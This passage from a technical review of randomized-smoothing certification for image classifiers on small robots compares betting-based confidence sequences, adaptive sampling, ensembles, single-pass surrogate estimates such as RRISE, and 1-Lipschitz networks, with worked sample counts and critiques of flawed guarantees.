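Three per cent of the images used four fifths of the samples. A robot would clearly do better without the fourth stage, because removing it would cut the average to about 1,300 samples and leave at most 3% more images without a certificate.

The saving depends on the ratio of the radius to σ. For a radius of 0.75 at the same σ, the method used only six times fewer samples. Certifying this radius, which is 3σ, requires more than 5,000 unanimous samples, so the first two stages could reject images but not certify them. They still removed 60% of the images. Training the model to predict consistently under noise increased the saving at radius 0.25 from 20-fold to 34-fold.

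### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true probability. The robot can therefore check the interval after any sample and stop as soon as it has an answer. Voráček describes two ways to build a confidence sequence.

The simpler method recomputes a Clopper-Pearson interval each time the number of samples doubles. It allows the k-th check a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), which is α/2 for the first check, α/6 for the second and α/12 for the third. The total never exceeds α, however long the sampling continues.

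The second method treats sampling as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next sample will return the candidate class. The odds are fair if the top-class probability is exactly p₀, so a winning bet on the candidate class pays 1/p₀ times the stake, and a winning bet against it pays 1/(1 − p₀) times the stake. No strategy makes money on average at fair odds, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the money reaches 1,000, the robot can reject p₀ at α = 0.001.

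For a fixed radius, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the candidate class from a separate run, and set p₀ = Φ(R/σ). Start with one unit of money.
2. Before each sample, estimate the top-class probability as q = (H + ½)/(t + 1), where t is the number of samples so far and H is how many returned the candidate class.
3. Draw the sample. Multiply the money by q/p₀ if it returns the candidate class and by (1 − q)/(1 − p₀) if it doesn't.
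4. If the money has reached 1/α, stop. Certify the radius if the candidate's share of the samples is above p₀, and reject it if the share is below.
5. If the number of samples reaches a preset maximum, stop without a certificate.

If q is a poor estimate, the test needs more samples, but the guarantee still holds because the odds are fair however the gambler bets. Passing the test also rules out every probability below p₀, since lower values fit the observed counts even worse.

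Being able to stop at any time requires some extra samples. The table shows how many samples the betting method needs for the radii given earlier, again with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Radius | All agree | One disagrees | Five disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 25 | 35 | 61 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 76 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 459 | 610 | 1,015 |

These counts are 27% to 53% higher than for a test with n fixed in advance. But the robot doesn't have to predict how many samples will disagree, and it can quickly abandon images that are unlikely to be certified. If only half the samples return the candidate class, the test rejects a radius of 0.5 after about seven samples. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured for ResNet-110 on the Jetson, 459 samples take 0.42 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for a standard certificate. Energy use falls from about 1.4 kilojoules to 6 joules.

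Voráček compared the betting method with staged sampling on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-40-2 network and σ = 1. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image has the target radius, for this network and a second one trained in the same way.

| Radius | Staged, first network | Betting, first network | Staged, second network | Betting, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
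| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,266 | 1,665 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

Betting saved between 17% and 73% of the samples. Retraining alone quadrupled the number of samples needed at radius 0.5, presumably because more images ended up close to the threshold. A designer should therefore measure the average number of samples on the robot's own network and images. The time per decision at radius 0.5 fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds on the first network, using hardware that Voráček does not name. On that network, the doubling method needed 18% to 25% more samples than betting, although Voráček checked after every 10% increase in samples instead of every doubling.

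Confidence sequences suit small computers. The gambler's money depends only on how many samples agreed, not on their order, so the robot can run a batch and check once at the end. It can also store a table of the lowest count that certifies the radius after each number of samples. Voráček shows how to compute this table for up to N samples in at most 2N steps, after which a microcontroller only needs to count and compare. Voráček also filled each batch with noisy copies of several undecided images, which would help a robot with several objects in view. Because the intervals cover every radius at once, a robot that has certified 0.25 can continue towards 0.5 without using any more of its allowed failure probability.

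The same work improves the ordinary interval for a fixed n. The Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly too cautious because a count can take only whole values, and Voráček removes the excess caution by adding a random number to the calculation. With 40 unanimous samples, this raises the median radius by about 6%. However, the same frame can then get a different radius each time, and redrawing the random number until the radius looks good invalidates the guarantee.

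*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends betting to networks that output scores instead of votes. It bounds the average margin between the top class's score and the highest other score. The interval narrows faster when the margin varies little between noisy copies. The bound applies to a smoothed model that averages scores, so a designer cannot use it in the formula for majority votes.

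### Accepting a slightly smaller radius

Some applications need a radius for each image but can accept one slightly smaller than the best available. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) chooses the number of samples separately for each image. The method first draws 1,000 samples to get a rough interval for the top-class probability. A precomputed table then gives the smallest number of samples that keeps the expected loss of radius below a limit, such as 0.05, compared with using 100,000 samples.

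On 500 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and σ = 1, choosing the sample size for each image shortened certification from 962 to 250 minutes on an RTX 2080 Ti, with an average of 26,000 samples per image. Giving every image 26,000 samples took just as long but produced a lower average radius (0.917 instead of 0.958, counting misclassified images as zero). One image lost 0.35 of its radius this way, while no image lost more than 0.05 with the image-specific method.

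On CIFAR-10 the method averaged about 22,000 samples per image, or 20 seconds for ResNet-110 on the Jetson. That is far too slow for a moving robot, but it would cut the time to certify 500 test images on the board from about 13 hours to under three. The method uses most of its samples on images with a very high top-class probability, where extra samples add the most radius. A test for one modest radius, by contrast, finishes those images first.

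The published procedure has a statistical flaw. It uses the first 1,000 samples to decide how many more to draw, then reuses them in the final bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the number of samples does not depend on the results. Drawing fresh samples for the final bound would fix this and add about 4% to the average computation on ImageNet.

Alternatively, sampling can continue until a confidence sequence gives a narrow enough interval. Voráček needed about 47,000 samples on average to narrow the interval for the top-class probability to a width of 0.02, and 200,000 for a width of 0.01. Staged sampling needed 95,000 and 769,000 for the same widths. Voráček also calls Chen and colleagues' rule for the sample size a heuristic.

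### What a hundred samples can certify

The simplest economy is to run the standard procedure with fewer samples and accept the smaller radii. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured what this costs, using the networks that Cohen and colleagues had published. They also derived an approximate rule for the average share of the ideal radius that n samples keep:

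share kept ≈ 1 − 1.64 z/√n,

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The rule treats the number of agreeing samples as normally distributed and assumes that most images have a high top-class probability. The table compares it with their measurements on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. Both share columns are relative to 10,000 samples.

| Samples (n) | Average radius | Share kept, measured | Share kept, by the rule |
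|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.090 | 23% | below zero |
| 50 | 0.152 | 39% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.203 | 53% | 49% |
| 250 | 0.258 | 67% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.319 | 83% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.385 | 100% | 100% |

Certifying with 100 samples keeps half the radius and takes a hundredth of the computation. The rule is accurate enough for planning from about 100 samples upwards but fails below 50, and a robot that samples within one frame often uses fewer than 50. On ImageNet at the same σ, 100 samples kept 44% of the radius and 1,000 kept 70%, so the loss was larger than the rule implies.

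Designers can use the rule to estimate the radius that more samples would give and decide whether they are worth the time, but the certified radius must be computed from the samples actually drawn.

Seferis and colleagues also use the same samples to choose the class and compute the bound. Because a certificate needs a bound above one half, reusing the samples at most doubles the failure probability, so running the test at α/2 restores the guarantee.

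Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extended the approach to models that take an image and text as input and produce text. They propose treating a robot's commands, such as "base-forward" or "gripper-open", as classes, so the smoothed model returns the most common command. Their experiments tested whether LLaVA 1.6 refuses harmful requests and did not include robot control.

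They also timed the certificates on four A100 cards. Up to about 50 samples took 1.6 seconds, nearly the same as a single run, because all the noisy copies fitted into one batch. A hundred samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. On any parallel processor, a designer should use at least as many samples as the hardware can process in about the time of a single run.

### Ensembles

An ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, makes each sample more reliable, whereas the methods so far reduce the number of samples for a given base model. Horváth and colleagues trained several copies of one network from different random starting points. Noise changes the copies' scores in partly different ways, so averaging cancels some of the error and raises the top-class probability.

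On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten ResNet-110 networks raised the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.648. On ImageNet at σ = 1, an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks raised it from 0.875 to 0.968. Both results used 100,000 samples per image, and each sample required running every network in the ensemble.

On a small robot, using an ensemble means taking fewer samples. Suppose the robot can run a network 300 times, either as 300 samples from one network or as 100 from an ensemble of three. If all samples agree, the single network certifies a radius of 2σ and the ensemble only 1.5σ. If 90% of the single network's samples agree, its radius is 0.97σ, and the ensemble needs nearly 95% agreement to match it. With a few hundred runs or fewer, a single network is usually the better choice.

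Horváth and colleagues reduce computation by running the networks in order of accuracy and stopping if the first K agree. The theorem still holds because the base model can be any fixed procedure that turns an image into a class, including one that sometimes stops early. With ten networks and K = 2, certification was 3.25 times faster and kept 81% of the gain in average radius. Each sample still took about as much computation as three network runs.

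Early agreement (K = 5) and staged sampling together cut the ensemble's time to certify a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25 by a factor of 67. The ensemble still needed the equivalent of about 15,000 runs of one network per image, five times the 3,000 or so needed by a single network with the same training and staged sampling. Its certified accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 66.0% for the single network.

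Ensembles look more useful for robots as a replacement for a large network. After ordinary noise training, three ResNet-20 networks outperformed one ResNet-110, though together they have only 47% of its parameters. Their relative speed depends on the board, so a designer would have to time both.

### Choosing a target radius and a maximum number of samples

Fixing a target radius helps when the robot can stop sampling early and use the remaining time for other objects, or let its computer idle. If the robot always uses its whole frame budget on one batch, fixing the radius saves nothing, because the ordinary bound gives the largest radius from the same counts.

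In either case, the plan should include enough samples to allow for some disagreement. Allowing for five disagreements takes about 2.5 times the minimum needed when all samples agree if n is fixed, and about 3.3 times with the betting method.

1. Time batches of the intended size on the board while the robot's other software is running. Let N be the number of samples available per object in the time allowed, after setting aside one run to choose the candidate class.
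2. For a single batch, plan for a radius of at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(2.5/N)). For a test that can stop early, replace 2.5 with 3.3 and make N the maximum number of samples. If the exponent gives a probability below one half, the time allowed is too short.
3. If this radius is smaller than the application needs, allow more time, use a faster network, or train with a larger σ and accept the loss of accuracy.
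4. Run the test on separate images from the robot's camera. If it certifies too few of them, lower the target radius and repeat. Fix the radius and N before measuring certified accuracy on the final test set.

The table applies the rule to the speeds given earlier for 32 × 32 images, with α = 0.001. The one-frame column assumes a single batch in 33 milliseconds, and the one-second column assumes the betting method.

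| Board and network | Target radius, one frame | Target radius, one second |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson, ResNet-110 | 0.28σ | 2.0σ |
| Jetson, SqueezeNet | 1.0σ | 2.4σ |
| Pi, SqueezeNet | none | 1.0σ |
| Pi, ShuffleNet | none | 1.6σ |

A robot that samples for a full second must use the same stored image throughout, because samples from different frames cannot be combined into one certificate. The maximum on sampling also limits how long an attacker can delay the robot. An attacker could keep the test undecided by moving images close to the threshold, and without a maximum the robot might sample until its battery ran out.

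## Replacing sampling with a single-pass estimate

Even the fast procedures in the previous section run the base model dozens of times per frame. Single-pass methods try to avoid this by estimating the top-class probability, p, in one run and putting it into the usual formula, σΦ⁻¹(p). The resulting certificate is sound only if p is a true lower bound, so these methods need a proven limit on the estimate's error.

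Of the three methods described here, only RRISE has such a proof, and the proof allows far more errors than sampling does. Accelerated Smoothing has no proof. Lin and colleagues claim a guarantee for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, but their results imply that most of its lower bounds are false on a network trained without noise.

### How Laplace-Bridged Smoothing works

If a network were linear, Gaussian noise on its input would produce Gaussian noise on its output, and one could calculate the spread exactly. Lin and colleagues treat the network as linear around each frame.

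1. Run the network on the frame without noise. Keep the features φ (the output of all layers but the last) and the class scores μ = Wφ, where W is the last layer's weights.
2. Compute the Jacobian J, which lists how fast each feature changes with each pixel. Assume that noise ε changes the features by exactly Jε.
3. Calculate the spread of the class scores. The noise contributes a covariance of σ²WJJᵀWᵀ. Two smaller calculations add uncertainty about W, based on how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights.
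4. Convert the Gaussian over scores into a Dirichlet distribution, whose draws are lists of class probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the "Laplace bridge". With K classes, and v_k as the variance of class k's score, the Dirichlet parameter for class k is a_k = (1/v_k) [1 − 2/K + (e^(μ_k)/K²) Σ e^(−μ_j)], summed over all classes j.
5. Take the class with the largest parameter as the prediction. Draw 100,000 lists and count how often that class has the highest probability. Turn the count into a lower bound p with the Clopper-Pearson method, and report the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

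The last step resembles the standard procedure, but it samples from the Dirichlet distribution instead of the network. More draws make the estimate for the Dirichlet distribution more precise, but they do not reduce the difference between that distribution and the network. The draws are also unnecessary, because a one-dimensional numerical integral gives the same probability.

### Speed on a Jetson and a Raspberry Pi

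The table gives the times per CIFAR-10 image that Lin and colleagues measured, and their speedups over drawing 100,000 samples. The last two columns, calculated from the sampling speeds given earlier, show how many real samples the same board could draw in the same time and the largest radius those samples could certify at α = 0.001.

| Board and network | Time | Speedup | Frames at 30 per second | Real samples in that time | Largest radius |
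|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson, ResNet-110 | 2.8 s | 33× | 84 | 3,050 | 2.84σ |
| Jetson, SqueezeNet | 1.2 s | 28× | 36 | 3,603 | 2.89σ |
| Pi, SqueezeNet | 1.4 s | 494× | 42 | 202 | 1.83σ |
| Pi, ShuffleNet | 0.9 s | 267× | 27 | 374 | 2.09σ |

The shortest of these times is as long as 27 frames at 33 milliseconds each, so a robot could use the method only when it stops to look at something.

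The speedups are large because they are measured against 100,000 samples. In the same 0.9 to 2.8 seconds, a robot running a noise-trained network of the same size could draw real samples and get a sound certificate with a radius of up to about 0.9 to 1.4 at σ = 0.5, which would be enough for most applications.

The method needs only one forward run but takes as long as 3,050 runs of ResNet-110. Lin and colleagues do not break down the time, but the Jacobian and the 100,000 draws probably account for most of it. With SqueezeNet, the method takes about as long on the Pi as on the Jetson, although the Pi runs the network itself 21 times more slowly. The Jacobian also takes longer to compute with more classes. On an A100, the method took 0.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds for an ImageNet image.

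### Why most of its bounds are false

Lin and colleagues compared their method with real sampling on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-110 and σ = 0.5. The table shows certified accuracy. The second column gives Φ(R/σ), the top-class probability an image needs to be certified at radius R.

| Radius | Probability needed | Sampling, no noise training | Sampling, noise training | Laplace-Bridged, no noise training |
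|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 8.4% | 63.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.691 | 4.8% | 51.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.8% | 41.4% | 81.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.977 | 0.0% | 21.8% | 75.2% |

If the network trained without noise is the same in both columns, as the labels imply, the last column cannot be the gain in certified robustness that Lin and colleagues describe. With 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies almost every image whose top-class probability is above 0.51. It certified the right class on 8.4% of the images, so on nearly all the others the right class has a probability below 0.51. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing gives the right class a lower bound of at least 0.977 on 75.2% of the images, so on about two thirds of the test set its bound is that high although the true probability is near one half or lower.

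Bad luck in sampling cannot explain this, since the failure probability was 0.001 per image. Lin and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their figures. A false bound leaves the robot without a proof of robustness, but an attack may not exist, because a smoothed model can be more stable than the theorem guarantees.

One cause is the linear approximation, which Lin and colleagues derive for noise with a small norm. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical norm of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, which is 55 times as long as a perturbation of radius 0.5. Real sampling shows that such noise destroys this network's accuracy, but the Jacobian describes only the network's behavior very close to the clean image, where the network works well.

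Converting to a Dirichlet distribution can introduce a large error of its own. Suppose there are ten classes, the leading class's average score is 10 higher than each of the other nine, and noise gives the ten scores independent Gaussian distributions with equal variance. The table compares how often the leading class comes first under these Gaussians and under the Dirichlet distribution that step 4 produces from them.

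| Standard deviation of each score | Leading class first, Gaussian | Leading class first, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 34% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 20% | over 99.9% |

At a standard deviation of 10, a correct calculation from the Gaussian would result in abstention. However, the Dirichlet parameters are 19.8 for the leading class and 0.009 for each of the others, so practically every draw puts the leading class first and the method reports its maximum radius of about 3.8σ. This happens because a_k grows exponentially with the score but falls only in inverse proportion to the variance. Scores in a real network are not independent, so the table illustrates the problem but does not measure how often it occurs.

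Lin and colleagues prove a theorem about this step that bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the distribution of class probabilities that the Gaussian implies and the Dirichlet distribution. The bound is C‖Σ‖ plus smaller terms, where Σ is the covariance of the scores and C depends on their means. The theorem assumes that Σ is small, that the function turning scores into probabilities has bounded first and second derivatives, and that both distributions are smooth near their centre. Lin and colleagues argue that certification mostly involves cases where Σ is small, but they do not show that this holds at σ = 0.5.

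Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem does not support a certificate. It compares the Dirichlet distribution with the Gaussian, which is an approximation of unknown quality. Lin and colleagues also do not calculate C or subtract anything from p to allow for the error. Their proof uses a Dirichlet distribution whose average equals the class probabilities at the average scores, but the formula in step 4 produces a distribution with a different average. For ten classes with a lead of 5, the leading class would average 0.94 in the proof's distribution but averages 0.64 in the formula's.

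The effect of noise training is another warning sign. It raised certified accuracy at every radius in the table with real sampling, but slightly lowered it with Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. Lin and colleagues explain that noise training brings the classes' scores closer together and makes their approximation less accurate. A simpler explanation is that the method measures how confident the network is on the clean image.

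A case with two classes and no uncertainty about the weights supports this reading. Let m be the winning class's lead in score on the clean image, and g the gradient of that lead with respect to the pixels. In a linear network, noise of level σ gives the lead a standard deviation of σ‖g‖. The winning class therefore comes first with probability Φ(m/(σ‖g‖)), and the radius is m/‖g‖ because σ cancels. This radius is the distance to the class boundary under a linear approximation of the network at the clean image. Real networks are nonlinear, so the actual distance can differ.

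An attack would be an easy way to test whether the radii describe the single-pass classifier that the robot actually runs. If the figure of 81.1% applied to that classifier, no attack with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 could reduce its accuracy below 81.1%. Lin and colleagues report no attacks. Their network was not trained against perturbations, and the iCub experiments showed that barely visible changes can fool networks of this kind, so it would be surprising if it passed. A designer considering the method should run this test, and should treat the radii as estimates even if the network passes.

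### Accelerated Smoothing

A network can also learn to predict the results of sampling. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) ran a noise-trained base model on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image and recorded the share the model assigned to each class. They then trained a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image. Collecting the samples took 180 to 190 hours. Training the surrogate on a V100, a data-centre graphics card, took 15 minutes for a ResNet-20 and 70 minutes for a ResNet-110.

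To certify a new image, the method first runs an ordinary smoothed prediction with 100 samples. If the surrogate's leading class differs from the predicted class, the method abstains. Otherwise, it multiplies the surrogate's share for that class by 100,000 and treats the result as a count of samples. The Clopper-Pearson method converts this count into a lower bound on the class's probability.

The Clopper-Pearson method accounts only for random error in drawing samples. Here no samples are drawn, and the method does not cover errors in the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate predicts a share of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.85, the "lower bound" is 0.948 and the reported radius is 1.62σ, although the theorem supports only 1.04σ.

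Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate can overestimate the radius, but emphasise that certified accuracy falls by only 5% to 10% on average compared with sampling. However, an average can be close to the sampling result even when the surrogate overestimates the radius on some images and underestimates it on others, and each overestimate may be a false certificate.

Later tests suggest that overestimates are common. In Lin and colleagues' tests with noise training and σ = 0.5, Accelerated Smoothing certified 30.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, compared with 21.8% for sampling. Sampling with 100,000 samples certifies nearly every image that qualifies, so more than a quarter of the surrogate's certificates at that radius appear to be too large, if both methods used the same base model. Park and colleagues measured the error directly with their own version of the surrogate.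 On CIFAR-10, they had to subtract 0.28 from its top probability to get a valid bound for three quarters of the images, and 0.61 for nine tenths.

The speedup is also less impressive on a robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues claim a speedup of nearly 600 times, but Lin and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds against 9.8 on an A100, a speedup of about 25 times. The method also still needs 100 samples to check the class, which take a whole frame's time with SqueezeNet on the Jetson.

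Those 100 samples could certify a radius of up to 1.50σ with the full guarantee. The surrogate takes only the clean image as input, so its top class can serve as the candidate without using any samples, which leaves all 100 for the bound.

### RRISE and conformal calibration

RRISE, Park and colleagues' method, also trains a surrogate on sampled class shares, but it measures the surrogate's errors before using its output. The surrogate is a copy of the base model with a retrained last layer. Park and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy. This loss is proportional to the target shares, so random errors in the sampled shares do not bias the training. The Jensen-Shannon divergence that Bhardwaj and colleagues used lacks this property.

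Starting the surrogate from the base model seems to matter more than the choice of loss. On CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), the Accelerated Smoothing surrogate reached only 17.8% accuracy from a random start, but 40.0% when Park and colleagues started it from the base model. RRISE reached 33.9%.

The measurement of errors is called conformal calibration. It uses M images that played no part in training and works as follows.

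1. For each calibration image, record q, the surrogate's probability for its leading class.
2. Run the base model on many noisy copies of the image, and compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the true probability of that class, with failure probability β.
3. Subtract the bound from q. The result shows how far the surrogate may have overestimated.
4. Sort the M results, and let δ be the one in position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, or zero if that result is negative.

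For a new image from the same source, Park and colleagues prove that

top-class probability ≥ q − δ, with probability at least 1 − β − γ.

The proof assumes that the new image is interchangeable with the calibration images. The new image's overestimate is then equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 values, so it exceeds δ with probability at most γ. The Clopper-Pearson bound fails with probability at most β, so the total probability of failure is at most γ + β.

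The robot runs the surrogate once and computes the radius as σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). It can also check whether q − δ is above one half. If it is, the surrogate's class is also the smoothed model's class, with the same probability, because two classes cannot both have a probability above one half.

The usefulness of the estimate depends on the size of δ. In their main comparison, Park and colleagues set β = 0.001 and γ = 0.249, so a quarter of the bounds may be false, whereas sampling normally allows one in a thousand. The table gives the δ they report for stricter settings on CIFAR-10. The largest radius applies when the surrogate is certain (q = 1). The last column gives the number of real samples, all unanimous, that would certify the same radius with the same failure probability.

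| Failures allowed (β + γ) | Offset δ | Largest radius | Real samples for the same radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 2.05σ | 69 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.08σ | 16 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.77σ | 13 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.25σ | 10 |

At failure levels of 10% or less, 16 real samples match the best that RRISE can do on CIFAR-10, and the Jetson can draw 36 in one frame even with ResNet-110. RRISE does worse on harder datasets. With 100 classes, δ is 0.57 at the 5% failure level, so q − δ is always below one half and the method cannot certify any image. Matching the usual α of 0.001 would require about 2,000 calibration images if β and γ were equal, and δ would then be the largest overestimate among those images.

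Park and colleagues report that certified accuracy at radius 0 stays within 0.84 percentage points of sampling on four datasets. This figure probably does not account for δ, because certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 33.91% at every failure level, including those where δ is above one half and no image can be certified. The figure therefore seems to measure how often the surrogate predicts the right class, which is weak evidence about the radii. This is inferred from their tables; they do not state it.

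In sampling, the failure probability α applies to each image separately, however unusual the image is, whereas RRISE's failure rate is an average over images and calibration sets, so its errors can all fall on one kind of object. If the surrogate overestimates robustness for a glass door, it will probably do so in every frame as the robot approaches, while the sampling procedure draws new samples for each frame and so has another independent chance to be correct.

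Preparing the surrogate for CIFAR-10 took 500 million runs of the base model, 10,000 for each of 50,000 training images. Park and colleagues calculate that, compared with drawing 10,000 samples per image, RRISE needs to process 50,000 to 100,000 images, depending on the dataset, to save as much computation as its preparation used. At 30 frames a second, a camera captures 100,000 images in 56 minutes. Compared with methods that adapt the number of samples to each image, the same saving takes about 200,000 images on CIFAR-10.

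A small robot would not draw 10,000 samples per frame. If it would otherwise draw 100, a single-pass estimate takes about 5 million frames, or 47 hours of continuous operation, to save as many model runs as its preparation used. This calculation also counts a run on a server the same as a run on the robot, where time is much scarcer. Designers should decide by the time available per frame and consider the preparation separately. They may be able to shorten the preparation, since surrogates trained on 500 samples per image behaved much like those trained on 10,000.

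### Robot frames that differ from the calibration images

Park and colleagues list as limitations calibration under changing conditions, the preparation required, the need for a separate surrogate for each noise level, and having tested only on image classification. For a robot, changing conditions are the most serious of these. A surrogate calibrated on daylight images may overestimate far more often at dusk or after someone rearranges the room, and the failure rate can then exceed β + γ by any amount. A sampled certificate avoids this problem because it is computed from the frame itself.

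Calibrating on the robot's own frames helps only if the frames are varied. A thousand consecutive frames from one corridor are nearly identical and contain little information about the next room. Designers should take calibration frames from many separate runs, ideally only a few from each.

Calibration needs no labels, so a robot could save frames during the day and recalibrate while charging. With ResNet-110 on a Jetson, recalibrating on 1,000 frames would take about two and a half hours at 10,000 samples per frame, or about 15 minutes at 1,000 samples per frame. Fewer samples give looser bounds and therefore a larger δ.

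A robot can also check for drift while it works. Occasionally, it draws a few hundred real samples for a frame and computes an upper confidence bound on the probability of the surrogate's class. If the surrogate's bound, q − δ, is above this upper bound, the surrogate's bound was false. If this happens at a rate above β + γ, the robot should stop relying on the surrogate until someone recalibrates it. These checks detect gradual changes but come too late for sudden ones.

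### Attacked frames

An attacker chooses a frame because the model errs on it, so an attacked frame is not exchangeable with the calibration images. Conformal calibration therefore gives no guarantee for it, even if the clean frames closely match those images.

Suppose the clean frame shows a person and has a valid certificate of radius 0.4, and an attacker alters it by 0.3. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed model still returns "person". But a robot using RRISE instead runs the surrogate on the altered frame. The surrogate is a single network without added noise, and an attacker can follow its gradients. It may return "floor" with high confidence. The calculated radius is then positive, and the robot has a certificate for the wrong class.

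With real sampling, a large enough radius on the received frame rules out that an attacker changed the class. A surrogate's estimate cannot rule this out, because the attacker may have changed the estimated radius too. This weakness matters more than the 25% failure rate, since attacks are the reason for computing a certificate. Park and colleagues prove that the surrogate and the smoothed model agree on random frames from the calibration source, but their proof does not cover frames altered by an attacker. The surrogate may be harder to attack than an ordinary network because it inherits features from a noise-trained model, but an attack test can show only how well it resists known attacks.

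Accelerated Smoothing is safer in this one respect because it takes its class from 100 real samples and abstains if the surrogate disagrees. An attacker therefore has to change the smoothed prediction too, but can still inflate the radius or force an abstention. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing takes both the class and the radius from the clean run of the network, so it has the same weakness as RRISE.

Certifying a test set beforehand and having the robot make only smoothed predictions, as recommended earlier, avoids the problem.

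### Using an estimate to plan real samples

A surrogate can still save time if the robot uses it to decide how many samples to draw. The surrogate predicts a class and a probability from the clean frame, and the robot uses these to choose a radius and a number of samples before drawing them. The fixed-n test from the previous section remains sound because the choice does not depend on the noise in those samples.

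Suppose the surrogate gives a probability of 0.99. The robot could test for a radius of 1σ with 54 samples, allowing at most one to disagree. If 0.99 is correct, the test succeeds about 90% of the time. SqueezeNet on the Jetson processes the 54 samples in 18 milliseconds, roughly half a frame. If the surrogate gives 0.6, the robot can skip the test and use the time for another object.

In this arrangement, if the surrogate overestimates, the robot wastes some samples and loses a certificate, but the probability of a false certificate is still at most α, even if an attacker has fooled the surrogate. The surrogate therefore doesn't need to be calibrated for this purpose, and even the Laplace-Bridged estimate would be safe to use if it were fast enough.

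### Questions to ask of a single-pass certificate

1. Which classifier does the certificate cover, and which one does the robot run? If the certificate covers the smoothed model, the robot's class should come from real samples. A proof that the two classifiers agree must include attacked frames.
2. Where does the calculation subtract the estimate's error? RRISE subtracts δ. If a method puts its estimate straight into σΦ⁻¹(p), or allows only for luck in draws from its own approximation, the radius is an estimate.
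3. Do real samples agree? Take a few hundred test images, draw 10,000 samples for each from the same base model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the probability of the certified class. Count how often the claimed lower bound is higher. For 500 images at α = 0.001, more than two or three cases would be suspicious.
4. How many failures does the guarantee allow, and does the limit apply to each frame or to an average? A comparison with sampling is fair only at the same failure probability.
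5. Does certified accuracy fall when the settings become stricter? It should fall as δ grows, and it should rise when noise training makes the base model more consistent. If it does neither, it is probably measuring something else.
6. How many real samples could the same board draw in the same time? If the answer is more than about 40, ordinary sampling can already certify a radius of 1σ on clear images, with a failure probability of 0.001 for every frame.

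## Networks that can be certified without sampling

The single-pass estimates in the previous section are not proofs, because nobody knows how sensitive an ordinary network's output is to changes in its input. Designers can avoid this problem by building a network whose sensitivity has a known limit. The robot then runs the network without added noise and calculates a certificate that has no failure probability.

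Two kinds of network can be certified without sampling. 1-Lipschitz networks usually have certificates in the ℓ2 norm, like those from smoothing. Networks certified by interval bound propagation have certificates in the ℓ∞ norm, where the attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount ε. Both kinds need special training to give useful certificates.

### The radius of a 1-Lipschitz network

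A network is 1-Lipschitz if its vector of class scores never moves further than its input does. If an attacker changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.3, the vector moves by at most 0.3.

Let g be the gap between the two highest scores. To change the class, the attacker has to close this gap. The shortest way is to lower the top score by g/2 and raise its rival by g/2, which moves the point by √((g/2)² + (g/2)²) = g/√2. A perturbation shorter than that cannot move the scores far enough, so the certified radius is

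R = g/√2.

Suppose the network gives "person" a score of 0.90, "chair" 0.40 and every other class a lower score. The gap is 0.50 and the radius is 0.35. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would alter each value by about 1.6 grey levels.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives the general formula for the radius. If the scores can move up to L times as far as the input, a gap of g certifies a radius of g/(L√2). Ordinary convolutional networks also have an L, but it is unknown and usually large, so a large gap alone does not show that a prediction is robust. In one of the tutorial's examples, a ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

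Randomized smoothing also relies on a limit on how fast a score can change. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base model, which gives the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p). But a robot has to estimate p by sampling, whereas it can read a 1-Lipschitz network's scores directly from the output.

### Constraining the layers

The limits of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 2 could together stretch them by a factor of 1,024. If every layer has a limit of 1, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. ReLU, the common step that replaces negative values with zero, has a limit of 1. A linear layer's limit is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

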